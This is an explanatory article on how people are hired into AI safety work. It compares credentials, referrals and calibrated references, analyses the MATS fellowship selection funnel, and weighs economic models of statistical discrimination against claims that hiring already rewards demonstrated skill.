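# Credentials, referrals and personal networks in AI safety hiring

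## How people are hired into AI safety work

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Far more people want to work in the field than it has places for, and the people best able to judge applications are mostly senior researchers with other work to do. Employers and training programmes therefore rely a good deal on signals they can read quickly: where candidates have studied or worked, what they have published, and who will vouch for them. Supporters think a trusted colleague's recommendation is the best evidence an employer can get. Critics think this practice favours graduates of elite universities, staff of famous employers and members of the effective altruism (EA) community, a philanthropic movement that has funded and staffed much of the field.

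People often confuse three kinds of signal in this dispute. A credential is a formal or prestigious marker on a CV, such as a degree, a well-known university, a famous employer or a publication. A referral is an insider's recommendation that brings a candidate to an employer's attention, before or alongside an application. A reference is an assessment that the employer requests during selection from someone who has worked with the candidate.

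The same professor can give a student a credential by co-authoring a paper with them, a referral by telling a friend at a laboratory that the student is looking for work, and a reference by later answering the laboratory's questions about how the student copes when an experiment fails. Only the reference has to contain any detail about the student's work. Its usefulness depends on whether it is calibrated, meaning that the laboratory knows how freely the professor gives praise.

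### The employers

The best-known employers are the safety teams at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Non-profits such as Redwood Research and METR do technical research and test models. Governments have their own institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Funders employ grantmakers, who decide which non-profits can afford to hire.

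These employers recruit in different ways. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS, a large fellowship that matches early-career researchers with mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. He found that frontier AI companies separate safety research from building safety measures into products, and fill the product jobs largely from engineers they already employ. Zurek (2026) points out in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a degree in law or policy. A recommendation from an insider cannot substitute for these requirements.

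Zurek cites an estimate that 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide, and thinks one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), probably supplies well over half of the field's philanthropic money. A grantmaker told Zurek that hiring a young person who shares the funder's aims is usually a better choice than hiring an experienced outsider.

### From first contact to offer

Hiring usually begins with a search for candidates, followed by a CV screen, a test or interview, references and an offer. Organisations reorder or skip steps, but the sequence is regular enough to show where each signal, such as a credential or a referral, affects the decision.

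Referrals matter most at the start of the hiring process, when they bring candidates to an organization's attention. Pivotal Research, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, pays $1,000 to anyone who recommends a person it then accepts. The recommended person still has to get through an application form, a short video interview, a work task for a particular mentor and a personal interview.

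Organisations can also use network hiring, which means filling a post from among people their staff already know, with or without an open call. Zurek thinks this matters most for generalists, the people who run programmes and organisations. Most fellowships, the usual way into the field, select for research skill, so personal connections look like generalists' most promising route to a job. Zurek's evidence on this is anecdotal.

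Credentials matter most at the CV screen, because a reviewer with many applications has time to notice a university's name but not to read a thesis. Some employers play down credentials. Anthropic tells applicants to its fellowship that it cares much more about their ability to do research than about their credentials, and that they don't need a PhD, publications or previous machine-learning experience. This is a stated policy, though, and doesn't show how reviewers treat a CV with none of these.

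Tests and interviews come next. In MATS's current process, applicants first write essays and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants for empirical research then take one or two longer assessments, including a coding task of three to five hours. Those who advance apply to "streams", each a mentor or group of mentors with a shared research agenda. Mentors interview some applicants, often set their own work tests, and rank the people they want to take. Applicants rank the streams, and a matching process turns the two sets of rankings into offers.

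References usually come late in the application process. MATS asks for two names on the first form but contacts referees only in the second stage, for selected candidates. According to *Summer 2026*, its page on that cohort, referees fill in a form with set questions instead of writing a letter. An applicant who writes as yeedrag compared several fellowships in late 2025 and reported that MATS, Astra and ERA each asked for two references, ERA only after its first round, while SPAR and LASR asked for none. Astra and MATS shared references, so one referee's answers could count towards both applications.

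For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS also used an AI labeller to sort referees into eight types, such as "AI safety org" or "other industry", according to its *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. The label depends only on where the referee works, so a lukewarm reference from a safety organisation gets the same label as a glowing one. This makes the label closer to a credential than to an assessment.

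### Fellowships as a gate

AI safety fellowships are temporary, mentored research programmes. Pivotal's lasts nine weeks, MATS's main phase lasts ten to twelve weeks, and Anthropic's lasts four months. Zurek calls fellowships the default way for researchers to enter the field and expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish one in 2026.

Fellowships became a gate to jobs because they give employers evidence that an interview cannot. A mentor watches a fellow work for months and can then tell employers who know the mentor how the fellow did. Organisations value this evidence highly because supervisors are in short supply. Admission is therefore worth more than the training alone, because it gives fellows a credential for their CV immediately and may lead to a calibrated reference later.

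More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025, and the company reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to join it full time. Many of the rest took safety jobs elsewhere, but most fellows had to find their next job outside Anthropic. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* gives a figure of over 80% for Astra's first cohort.

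The programmes compiled these numbers about themselves, and the numbers don't show how many participants would have found safety jobs without the programmes. Outside counts also have weaknesses. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni, covers only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn and depends on subjective judgements about which jobs count as AI safety.

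Candidates also face selection before this stage. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* advises beginners to take several part-time, unpaid online programmes in a row until they have a strong research result. Its default starting point is SPAR, which has more than 200 participants and accepts about 20% of applicants.

Full-time programmes are much harder to enter. Pivotal says its acceptance rate is typically around 3% and puts similar programmes between 1% and 5%. Its *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* gives a slightly higher estimate for Pivotal. MATS advertises about 4–7%. The only figure for ERA is yeedrag's recollection of something like 1%.

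### The summer 2026 MATS funnel

MATS is the only programme with detailed public selection figures. They cover the summer 2026 cohort, the first for which MATS reviewed applications centrally instead of having each stream review its own. The counts below come from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
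| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the last stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Of the 189 ranked applicants, meaning those whom at least one mentor's team listed, 126 received offers and 63 went on a waitlist.

Two cuts removed most applicants. The first eliminated 1,187 people before any stream had considered them, based on a language model's scoring of their materials against a rubric. The mentors' teams then rejected 615 of the remaining 804. An applicant's chance of an offer was about one in seventeen at the outset and nearly one in six for those who reached the mentors. Published acceptance rates are therefore hard to compare, because a programme that counts only finished or shortlisted applications will appear much less selective than one that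 counts everyone.

Competition has also grown. MATS received 2,210 completed applications for its summer 2026 cohort (2,203 after analysts removed duplicates), compared with between 878 and 1,454 for each of the previous four cohorts, according to its *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*

These figures come from MATS (2026), an unsigned web report of 31 analyses, generated on 10 May 2026 and written in the first person to plan the autumn cohort. It draws on anonymised application records that only MATS would normally hold. It also mentions a "Sanyu-side" labelling step, and MATS's staff page lists a Sanyu who runs the application process. This suggests the report is an internal working document, but does not establish who wrote it.

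MATS's official pages are consistent with the report but don't confirm its counts. The 5.7% is within the 4–7% range that MATS advertises, and the 126 offers are close to the 120 fellows MATS announced on its summer cohort page.

The report's figures are inconsistent in places. About 600 people reached the last stage according to the text, but the table lists 804. The number of last-stage applicants in the empirical track is 638 in one analysis and 791 in another. According to the text, the theory and computing-infrastructure tracks had higher pass rates than the empirical track at most stages, but in the table 6.4% of empirical applicants received offers (107 of 1,683), compared with 2.2% in computing infrastructure (6 of 277). The tables seem safer to rely on than the text, but small differences within them deserve little weight.

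### Judging whether selection works

The funnel records whom MATS chose. Whether it chose well is a separate matter, and one that takes a little statistics.

The usual measure of a hiring signal is predictive validity, the correlation between what a selector saw at the time, such as a test score or a reference, and how well the person later performed. A value of 0 means the signal did not help predict performance, and 1 means it predicted performance perfectly. MATS can estimate this from the scores mentors give fellows for their work during the programme. The report has no such scores for summer 2026, so its evidence on performance comes from earlier cohorts.

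At MATS, scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, predicted who was admitted much better than they predicted who did well once admitted. Across three cohorts, an admitted applicant outscored a rejected one in 70–78% of random pairings. Among those admitted, the scores had about zero correlation with mentor evaluations. MATS calls this a paradox and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight for the next cohort.

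That may be right, but there is another possible explanation, range restriction. This is the weakening of a correlation that comes from observing only the people who were selected. Suppose a test has a correlation of 0.5 with performance across all applicants, and a programme admits the top 5.7% on that test alone. Everyone admitted has a high score, so the remaining differences between them are small and luck swamps them. The standard formula for the correlation among those admitted is

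r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²),

where r is the correlation among all applicants and u is the spread of scores among those admitted divided by the spread among everyone. If scores follow a bell curve, u here is about 0.38 and the correlation drops from 0.5 to about 0.21. In a cohort of a hundred or so fellows, a value that low is hard to tell from zero.

Selecting on several signals at once can distort how those signals relate to each other among the people admitted. If a programme admits people who either attended a famous university or submitted a brilliant work sample, everyone admitted without the famous university will have a brilliant sample, while some of the others will not. Among the fellows, attending a famous university will then seem to go with worse work, even if it makes no difference among applicants at large.

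Employers see a bad hire's work for months, but nobody evaluates what a wrongly rejected candidate goes on to do. MATS, for example, has no mentor evaluations for the 2,077 people who received no offer in summer 2026. It could have wrongly rejected many of them even if its selection methods are good. With a validity of 0.5 and the same bell-curve assumption, a programme admitting 126 people from 2,203 would pick only about a quarter of the 126 who would have done best.

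Some rejected candidates get an offer elsewhere or when they reapply. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an applicant describes being rejected in 2026 by Astra, OpenAI's safety fellowship and eight of the nine MATS streams they tried. The ninth stream, run by OpenAI's safety team, made them an offer. MATS says it routinely accepts people who have applied many times, and in its *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* returning applicants were more likely than first-time applicants to be ranked and to receive offers. This doesn't show how often the first rejection was a mistake, because some returning applicants may have been good enough the first time, but others will have improved since, and people who saw no prospect of improvement may never have reapplied.

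## The case for hiring people whom insiders can vouch for

The argument for hiring through trusted contacts starts from a shortage of supervisors. AI safety organisations have few senior researchers, and each can guide only a few junior colleagues well. A weak hire uses up supervision that the organisation can't easily replace, so before making an offer it wants to hear from people who have worked with the candidate.

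### The supervision bottleneck

John Teichman's 23 interviews for MATS Research give the fullest account of employers' reasoning. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organisations, which included funders, think tanks, AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety firms and government bodies.

Teichman found that technical organisations often lacked the capacity to develop junior researchers, even when they had the money to pay them. These organisations therefore looked for people who could set their own research agenda and contribute straight away with very little supervision.

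Those qualities are hard to see on a CV. A published paper is evidence that a group did good research, but it doesn't show who chose the question or how much help the first author needed, which someone who worked on the project would know. Teichman concluded that joint work, backed by a calibrated reference, was the "dominant hiring signal" and gave employers far richer evidence than credentials, interviews or publications.

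Interviewees also expected AI tools to make employers choosier. Experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed AI-written code, while junior engineers often accept it. Organisations therefore expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, and to put more weight on research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and set priorities without constant guidance. Research taste is hard to assess in a few hours of testing, so a former colleague's account of it becomes more valuable.

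BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes a similar bottleneck. Hiring managers told BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI risk, that they struggled most to find people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about the risks, but they would accept a strong record from outside the field. BlueDot's findings support the claim that employers want independence, but not that they need an insider to confirm it.

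The MATS interviews are good evidence of what employers say they trust, but they can't establish that the trust is well placed. Teichman describes his report as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study, and he doesn't say how many of the 23 interviewees ranked references first. He held fewer interviews about governance jobs than about technical ones. MATS also has a stake in the answer, because its fellowship becomes more valuable when employers trust its mentors' endorsements. Supervision was not the only constraint on hiring, since some large organisations had room for more staff but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount rules.

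### Knowing how much praise means

Generic academic references carry little weight with these employers. One complaint in the MATS Research interviews was that "every professor says their students are brilliant".

Michelle Hutchinson has spent over ten years as a hiring manager and occasional grantmaker in organisations connected with effective altruism. In *Some surprising hiring practices I follow* (2025), she writes that she tries to get calibrated references by finding referees who have worked with both her and the applicant. She already has some idea of how good these referees are at the skills in question and how effusive they usually are.

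She collects references widely and informally instead of relying only on the names an applicant supplies. Practice varies widely by sector. Large companies and local governments often confirm only a person's job and dates of employment, which protects them from disputes and makes it harder to use references for favours or threats. Start-up founders sometimes advise talking to almost everyone who knows a potential hire.

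Hutchinson suggests two reasons for the difference. First, a start-up with a few staff might fail because of one mediocre employee, whom a large company could absorb. Second, a referee who misleads a recruiter has something to lose in a small professional world, such as that of senior legal executives, where people will deal with each other again. AI safety organisations are often small and their staff often know each other, so both reasons would apply to much of the field.

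More controversially, Hutchinson wants to hear from people with a conflict of interest. Someone who shares a laboratory with a grant applicant knows the applicant's work well, but also benefits if the laboratory wins more grants. Banning referees with conflicts therefore excludes many of the best-informed ones. Hutchinson would instead find out how serious the conflict is and discount the reference accordingly. She also favours unstructured interviews, a separate and more disputed position.

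One commenter on Hutchinson's post, who also hires, agreed that informal references are useful but worried about how common they had become. The commenter thought these references could be "really biasing" and had started to decline most requests, usually asking whether the candidate had consented. An informal call to a candidate's current manager may reveal that the candidate is looking for another job. Former colleagues may have signed an agreement not to criticise someone who was dismissed. Because they can't explain why they won't comment, the caller may take their silence as a bad sign.

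The objection about consent is easier to meet than the one about bias. An employer can ask candidates before contacting anyone, though this warns them and may reduce candour. Bias is harder to address because an employer who gathers opinions from mutual acquaintances will hear most about candidates who have many of them. The same commenter nevertheless offered some support for the insider view, saying that the only times they had departed heavily from a formal process and hired well were when they had already worked extensively with the candidate.

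### Looking for people who haven't applied

References help an employer judge a candidate, but the employer has to find the candidate first. According to advice written for staff at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, an organisation that posts an advertisement and waits will probably miss the best people, because they aren't looking for a job. The advice is to go through employees' networks and ask well-connected people for names.

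The advice is to call rather than email, because people on a call take time to think. Asking about a particular skill, such as identifying the most important strategic questions in risk modelling, gets better names than asking for "the best" researcher. When someone declines, SaferAI's recruiters should also ask them to suggest someone else. The writer was sceptical of this at first but found it worked well.

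This advice covers referrals but not how to assess the people they bring in, so an organisation could follow all of it and still put every candidate through the same tests. Network hiring goes beyond this advice when staff recommendations replace the open call.

Siobhan Ball (2025) wrote in *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* that she would avoid a full hiring round until she had exhausted her professional networks. She had applied for about 25 jobs connected with effective altruism, each of which attracted hundreds of candidates. A commenter agreed that people you know, and people they recommend, give "a lot more signal", and added that open rounds often select for skill at writing CVs.

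Others replied that networks form through bias as well as merit. One of them estimated that a wrong hire costs three to five times as much as a hiring round, and expected network hiring to make wrong hires more common. Ball answered that the savings from network hiring would still outweigh the risk unless disastrous hires occurred more than 15–20% of the time. Neither side had data on how much network hiring changes that risk, and no source was given for the three-to-five estimate. Supporters of vouching also cite the cost of a bad hire, so the disagreement is about whether a trusted recommendation makes one less likely.

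### Shared mission

Many AI safety organisations want staff who care about the mission, and supporters also argue that former colleagues can help judge this. An applicant can learn what to say about the mission in an interview, but it is harder to fake years of conduct in front of colleagues.

Small organisations can't match the pay at large technology companies, so they have a practical reason to care about motivation. The managers who spoke to BlueDot wanted people who could explain in their own terms why the work matters and, ideally, had made career choices that reflected this.

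Commitment to the mission also matters more when an employer can't easily check the work. A commenter on *Altruistic organizations should consider counterfactuals* gave grantmaking as an example, because grantmakers hand out large sums, which creates many opportunities for conflicts of interest, and because it is hard to observe how well a charity analyst is doing. An employer who can't readily judge the output has to rely more on trust in the person.

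Insiders may not judge a candidate's commitment to the mission accurately. The animal movement has had the same debate, and *Talent value alignment and scaling the animal movement* concedes that shared values are "hard to measure directly". It suggests looking at sustained volunteering, relevant courses, participation in local groups and personal choices about giving, all of which it treats as imperfect signals. People who already live near a group and have time to volunteer can show several of these more easily. An insider's endorsement may therefore partly measure how long a person has been in the community.

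### A worked example

A small calculation makes the case for references more precise and shows how lacking one disadvantages a candidate. Suppose candidates' true quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so a candidate of quality 2 is better than about 98% of the pool. An interview score equals the candidate's true quality plus a random error with variance 2. A calibrated reference works the same way, but its error has a variance of only 0.5 and is independent of the interview's error. All these numbers are illustrative.

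A careful employer won't take a high interview score at face value, because people with very high scores tend to have been lucky as well as good. It moves the score towards the average of the pool, and moves it further when the score contains more error. With an average of 0, the best estimate of quality is

estimate = score / (1 + v),

where v is the variance of the error. For an interview alone, v is 2, so the employer divides the score by 3. A candidate of quality 2 will score 2 on average and get an expected estimate of 0.67.

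If the employer also has a calibrated reference, it weights each score by the inverse of its error variance, so the reference counts four times as much as the interview. The combined score has an error variance of

v = 1 / (1/2 + 1/0.5) = 0.4.

The employer now divides by 1.4, and the same candidate gets an expected estimate of 1.43.

Suppose the employer makes offers only to people whose estimated quality is at least 1.2. Allowing for luck in the scores, the candidate with a reference has about a 69% chance of an offer, compared with about 13% for the equally good candidate without one. The candidate without a reference needs an interview score of 3.6, well above what their true quality of 2 would normally produce.

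This employer doesn't favor its friends, and it correctly believes that known and unknown candidates are equally good on average. It passes over the strong unknown candidate because it can't tell them apart from a weaker one who happened to interview well. References also hurt some candidates. A candidate of quality −1 has an expected estimate of −0.33 after the interview, which falls to −0.71 after the employer also hears from the referee.

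The size of the advantage depends on how selective the employer is:

| Bar for an offer | Share of interview-only candidates who clear it | Share of candidates with a calibrated reference who clear it |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 81% | 72% |
| 0.6 | 15% | 24% |
| 1.2 | 1.9% | 7.8% |
| 1.8 | 0.09% | 1.7% |

When the bar is low, unknown candidates clear it slightly more often, because the employer has less evidence against the weak ones. With the bar at 1.2, candidates with a reference clear it about four times as often as unknown candidates, and at 1.8, about 18 times as often. If scarce supervision leads employers to raise the bar, it also increases the advantage of having a reference.

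Calibration matters so much because a letter containing the same information is much less useful to an employer who doesn't know how generous the referee is. By the same arithmetic, if generosity varies between referees with a variance of 4, the reference's total error variance rises from 0.5 to 4.5. The expected estimate for the candidate of quality 2 is then 0.84, not much better than the 0.67 from the interview alone.

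A conflicted referee can be more useful than that. Suppose the employer can subtract the usual exaggeration, and the remaining uncertainty about it has a variance of 1.5. The reference then contains as much error as the interview, and the two together give an expected estimate of 1.0. This supports Hutchinson's preference for discounting such references rather than banning them, provided the employer knows how much to subtract.

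### Unequal treatment without prejudice

Economists call this pattern statistical discrimination. In *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, Onuchic (2022) traces it to a model Edmund Phelps published in 1972 and contrasts it with Gary Becker's earlier account of employers who dislike hiring members of a particular group. The employer in Phelps's model cares only about productivity, and treats two people with the same score differently because the score is more reliable for one of them or because their groups differ on average.

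The worked example uses only the difference in reliability. Some supporters of network hiring also believe that people in the network are better on average. Ball, for instance, thinks that people in a professional network probably did something to deserve being there. If the employer believed that unknown candidates had an average quality of −0.3, its expected estimate of the strong unknown candidate would drop further, from 0.67 to 0.47. That belief might be wrong, and the employer would rarely find out, because it would hire few of the people who could disprove it.

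Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain objected in 1977 that Phelps's model did not describe economic discrimination. As Onuchic explains, if employers pay people exactly what they are expected to produce, two equally productive groups receive the same average pay, however noisy their scores. Within the less familiar group, noisier scores lower the pay of strong members and raise the pay of weak ones. Job offers are different because a candidate whose estimate falls just below the bar gets no offer. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), a study based on sending CVs to employers, similarly argues that noisier assessments lower employers' estimates, so fewer applicants clear a selective bar for callbacks.

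The model that most closely matches AI safety hiring comes from Cornell and Welch's *Culture, Information, and Screening Discrimination* (1996). In it, employers judge people from their own background more accurately and hire the best prospect from a large pool. The top applicant is then likely to share the employer's background, even though everyone knows that the groups are equally able and no employer prefers its own. Cornell and Welch expect this pattern to persist where quality is important but hard to observe, and AI safety employers describe research taste in those terms.

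All of this assumes that employers discount weak evidence properly. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues model an employer who picks the highest scores in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020). Scores with more error are more spread out, so if this employer is selective, it chooses too many people from the group it judges less accurately. In the worked example, if the employer applied its bar of 1.2 to the raw scores, 24% of interview-only candidates would clear it, compared with 16% of those with references. Emelianov and colleagues also prove that this employer would hire better people if it had to select the same share of each group.

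Real employers are probably somewhere in between, and *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* assumes that they don't fully adjust for the quality of their evidence. AI safety employers in the MATS study reported low regard for interviews and generic letters, which suggests that they do discount them to some extent, though this is only self-reported.

### The value of taking a chance

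The main economic counterargument is that uncertainty about a candidate can be an advantage. Suppose the employer in the worked example rates two candidates equally, at 1.0. The one with only an interview has about an 11% chance of being excellent, meaning a quality of 2 or more. The one who also has a calibrated reference has about a 3% chance, because the employer is less uncertain about that candidate's quality.

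An employer that can keep the good hires and let the others go should therefore sometimes prefer the unknown candidate. The economist Edward Lazear develops this idea in *Hiring Risky Workers* and predicts that firms in growing industries will favour young workers whose ability is uncertain. The first employer benefits only if it has some advantage over its rivals in keeping the workers who turn out well. Otherwise, rivals will bid up those workers' pay until the benefit is gone. AI safety is a growing field with many young applicants, so Lazear's argument points towards taking more gambles on outsiders.

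Supporters of vouching can answer that gambling on a candidate makes sense only when a trial uses few resources. In AI safety, a trial takes up the senior researchers' time that employers are trying to save, and dismissing someone after six months doesn't bring that time back. This is a good answer for jobs that need close supervision from the start, but a weaker one for work that an organisation can split into short, separate projects.

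Some of the organisations in the MATS Research interviews proposed four-week work trials designed purely for assessment, which would let them screen four to five times as many candidates but produce less research. Others wanted to observe candidates for longer, because three-month fellowship projects often failed to distinguish independent researchers from people who did well only under close supervision.

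The interviews also produced a proposal for standardised testimonials. Each mentor would rate departing fellows on the same qualities, including research taste, speed, communication and independence. Employers could then compare fellows without knowing every mentor personally, and a fellow who arrived with no contacts could leave with a reference that employers understood. Employers would still have to judge people whom no programme admits by their applications and interviews alone.

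## The case that hiring already rewards demonstrated skill

Some people who hire for AI safety jobs think applications and interviews already pick out the right candidates. In their view, contacts help a little, but offers mostly go to people who have shown they can do the work. Marius Hobbhahn gives the fullest version of this argument in *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (November 2023). He had applied for safety jobs without success in 2022 and then hired for Apollo Research, which he runs and which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

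### From applicant to employer

In late summer 2022 Hobbhahn was doing a PhD in machine learning. He had heard that AI safety needed many more researchers, so he expected to find a job easily. He settled on five or six organisations and estimated that he had a 5–20% chance of an offer from each and about a 50% chance of at least one. He reached the final stages at several but got no offers.

The rejections raised his opinion of the hiring process. When he felt he had done badly in an interview, a rejection soon followed. He often knew the people who got the jobs. Before learning who had been hired, he would suspect that the person was just well connected, but afterwards he thought that person was clearly a better fit for the job.

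Hobbhahn, who had conducted perhaps 70 to 100 interviews that year, judged the hiring process "mostly meritocratic". He had learned more about candidates from the interviews than he expected, and he thought it very hard to pass for a good machine-learning engineer for an hour without being one. He still saw some luck in the process, because an employer has only a CV and 3 to 10 hours of interviews to go on.

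His main advice is to finish a project close to the job you want and put it where employers can see it. He imagines two candidates for a job in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. Both know machine learning, care about the mission and have research ideas, but one has also spent three months on an interpretability project and published the code. Three months is short compared with the five or so years of education both have, but the employer can now judge that candidate's technical skill from the code and their persistence from the finished project. The candidate probably also enjoys the work, since they applied after three months of it.

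Hobbhahn thinks this is a better use of time than building a network or practising coding puzzles. It had worked for him. When people invited him to apply for a job or help with a project, they almost always mentioned one of his blog posts.

### Candidates who never get an interview

Hobbhahn's rejections are weaker evidence than they look. He says there are far more good applicants than jobs, and in that situation even an unfair process will usually result in a good hire.

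Suppose 500 people apply for one job, and 20 of them would do it equally well and better than everyone else. Five of the 20 have a contact who gets them an interview. The other 15 rely on their CVs, and the reviewer passes one in three. Ten excellent candidates therefore reach the interviews, which are perfectly accurate, so the employer hires one of the ten. An excellent candidate with a contact had a 1 in 10 chance of the job, while an equally good one without a contact had a 1 in 30 chance. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that insiders can have a large advantage even when interviews are accurate and the person hired is excellent.

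Hobbhahn was poorly placed to notice this advantage. As an applicant he passed the CV screen often enough to meet strong finalists, and as an employer he interviewed only people Apollo had already selected. He often knew the applicants who beat him, so he could judge them better than a stranger could, but this also means that many of them moved in his circles. His claim that contacts matter little would be more convincing if he had regularly lost to strangers.

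Hobbhahn had also written that a rejection without an interview meant "You clearly aren't there yet", and that the applicant should probably build skills for about six months before trying again. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who selects people to mentor through MATS, objected in the comments. He said he had screened many CVs and found it a "super noisy process" in which it was easy to be "overly credentialist". He thought some of the noise came from how prominently applicants displayed the important facts. Hobbhahn changed his sentence to "You might not be there yet" and cited Nanda's comment.

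Nanda's own applicants did a ten-hour work task. He learned so much more from it than from their CVs that he accepted many people who looked mediocre on paper and rejected others who looked strong. This supports Hobbhahn's case in one respect, because Nanda chose work over pedigree. It shows that the two methods favoured different people, but not that the people he accepted did better than those he would have picked from CVs. The method also takes a lot of time. If 1,000 people did a ten-hour task for one job, they would spend 10,000 hours on it before any marking began, which helps to explain why employers usually read CVs first.

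Publishing a project helps applicants partly because it gives a hurried reviewer something to recognise, much as a degree does. But Nanda warned that six months of learning may not produce anything so visible, and Hobbhahn says that projects are much harder to do alone. Hobbhahn recommends programmes such as MATS, but anyone who needs a programme's help to produce a good project must get through its selection process before they have much to show employers.

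### What employers have said since

In later accounts, employers describe a larger role for contacts. The employers MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 put most trust in joint work backed by a calibrated reference. Hobbhahn could fairly answer that joint work is demonstrated skill too, but only the other people on the project saw it. Someone who did equally good work alone can publish the result but has no collaborator who can explain how they reached it.

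Apollo's own hiring process still largely matches Hobbhahn's advice. Apollo Research's *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)*, a job advertisement still up in August 2026, is for a role studying how AI systems come to hide their real aims. Applicants can send links to their work. They have a screening interview, a take-home test of about two and a half hours, three technical interviews based on tasks from the job, and a final interview with Hobbhahn. Apollo leaves out general coding puzzles and suggests preparing with hands-on projects. It uses AI tools to help screen CVs, though it says a person also looks at each one.

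Google DeepMind's safety team has changed the skills it tests. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) say candidates may use AI coding agents in every engineering interview, and they expect most people who choose not to will fail. The team's short screening interview is deliberately hard to rehearse for.

Before that interview, though, applicants must pass a screen of their CV and an optional note. Farquhar and Shah find it especially hard to tell from a CV alone whether someone shares the team's concern about extreme risks from AI. They strongly encourage applicants to use the note to write one paragraph on why they would be good at the job and one on why they want it. Newcomers have to explain their change of direction there, while applicants who have already held a safety job have some evidence of their concern on their CV.

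### What employers ask for

Six prominent employers all give people without a degree some way to be hired. Anthropic writes on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that it cares about "what you can do, not where you learned to do it". It tells applicants to put open-source contributions, independent research or a thoughtful blog post at the top of their CV. OpenAI describes itself as "not credential-driven" in its *Interview guide* and welcomes people who have learned a new field quickly as well as established experts.

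Two Google DeepMind job advertisements, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) and *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026), accept practical experience in place of a degree. But the senior job also requires at least one scientific publication, and the advertisement gives no alternative.

The other two non-company routes in the table are METR's *Careers* page and GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, a three-month programme at an organisation that studies how to govern AI.

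| Employer and role | Degree | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, full-time jobs | Bachelor's, or an equivalent mix of education, training and experience | Depends on the level of the job |
| OpenAI, general policy | None named | Expertise, or signs of "high potential" |
| Google DeepMind, safety research engineer | Bachelor's, or equivalent practical experience | Three years, and work with research teams |
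| Google DeepMind, senior staff safety scientist | PhD, or equivalent practical experience | Six years, and at least one publication |
| METR, general careers page | None named | None named |
| Apollo Research, research scientist or engineer | No formal background needed | No industry experience needed |
| GovAI, research fellowship | No strict requirement | No specific requirement |

GovAI adds that it expects the most promising applicants to have relevant graduate study, research experience or professional experience. A reviewer can follow every rule in the table and still rank the applicants with doctorates first.

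The stages after the CV also vary, but METR, GovAI and OpenAI all give candidates who pass the first cut several chances to show skill. METR's process can include a coding screen, paid work tests, interviews and a paid in-person trial of about two days. GovAI gives applicants who pass its first written stage a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who advance take a paid work test, and the interview and reference checks come last. OpenAI sets skills tests and holds four to six hours of final interviews, after which it may ask for references.

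### Who gets the jobs

Anthropic is unusual in giving figures for the people it has hired. About half of its technical staff have PhDs, about half had no previous machine-learning experience, and some never went to college. So a PhD is not essential there. But the figures don't show how many staff had neither a PhD nor machine-learning experience, because the two halves may overlap. A physicist with a doctorate, for example, could belong to both. The share with neither could be anything from almost none to about half.

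The figures also don't show whether a PhD improves an applicant's chances, since that depends on how many applicants have one. If half of applicants do, people with and without PhDs are equally likely to get an offer. If only a fifth do, those with PhDs are four times as likely to get one. Even a fourfold gap wouldn't prove that reviewers favour the degree itself, because people learn to do research during a PhD.

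Individual careers can at least show what is possible without a PhD. Nanda has only an undergraduate degree, and he joked in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the most important thing he had done was avoid wasting five years on a PhD. How many staff come from elite universities is a separate question, because someone without a doctorate may still have a famous university on their CV.

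### Open work and contests as a way in

The strongest support for the skill-based view would be a steady supply of people who got safety jobs through public work without knowing anyone. METR offered one such route when it invited people to take on paid tasks through a "task bounty" and said it might consider those who did especially well for a full-time job. Strangers could enter and METR would see their work, but the offer doesn't show that METR hired anyone this way.

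Most of the success stories come from OpenAI and concern AI jobs in general. In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), a recording of a careers event, the host recalled the company's chief executive talking about a researcher who had no conventional AI training and became a "superstar". She thought staff had found the researcher on the code-sharing site GitHub. She also mentioned a former professional poker player who joined a research residency, and a professional classical pianist who came in through the residency programme, which doesn't require a background in AI research.

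Sarah Warkov, who looks for candidates for OpenAI's robotics team, said at the same event that she reviews more than 1,000 applicants a month and that her decision is "rarely about a single credential". She likes to see side projects, hackathons and open-source contributions that other people have adopted. She also searches the results of Rubik's Cube competitions for people to approach. Anyone who can solve the puzzle can compete, but it is hard to call a high ranking evidence of skill at the job. It works more like a non-university credential.

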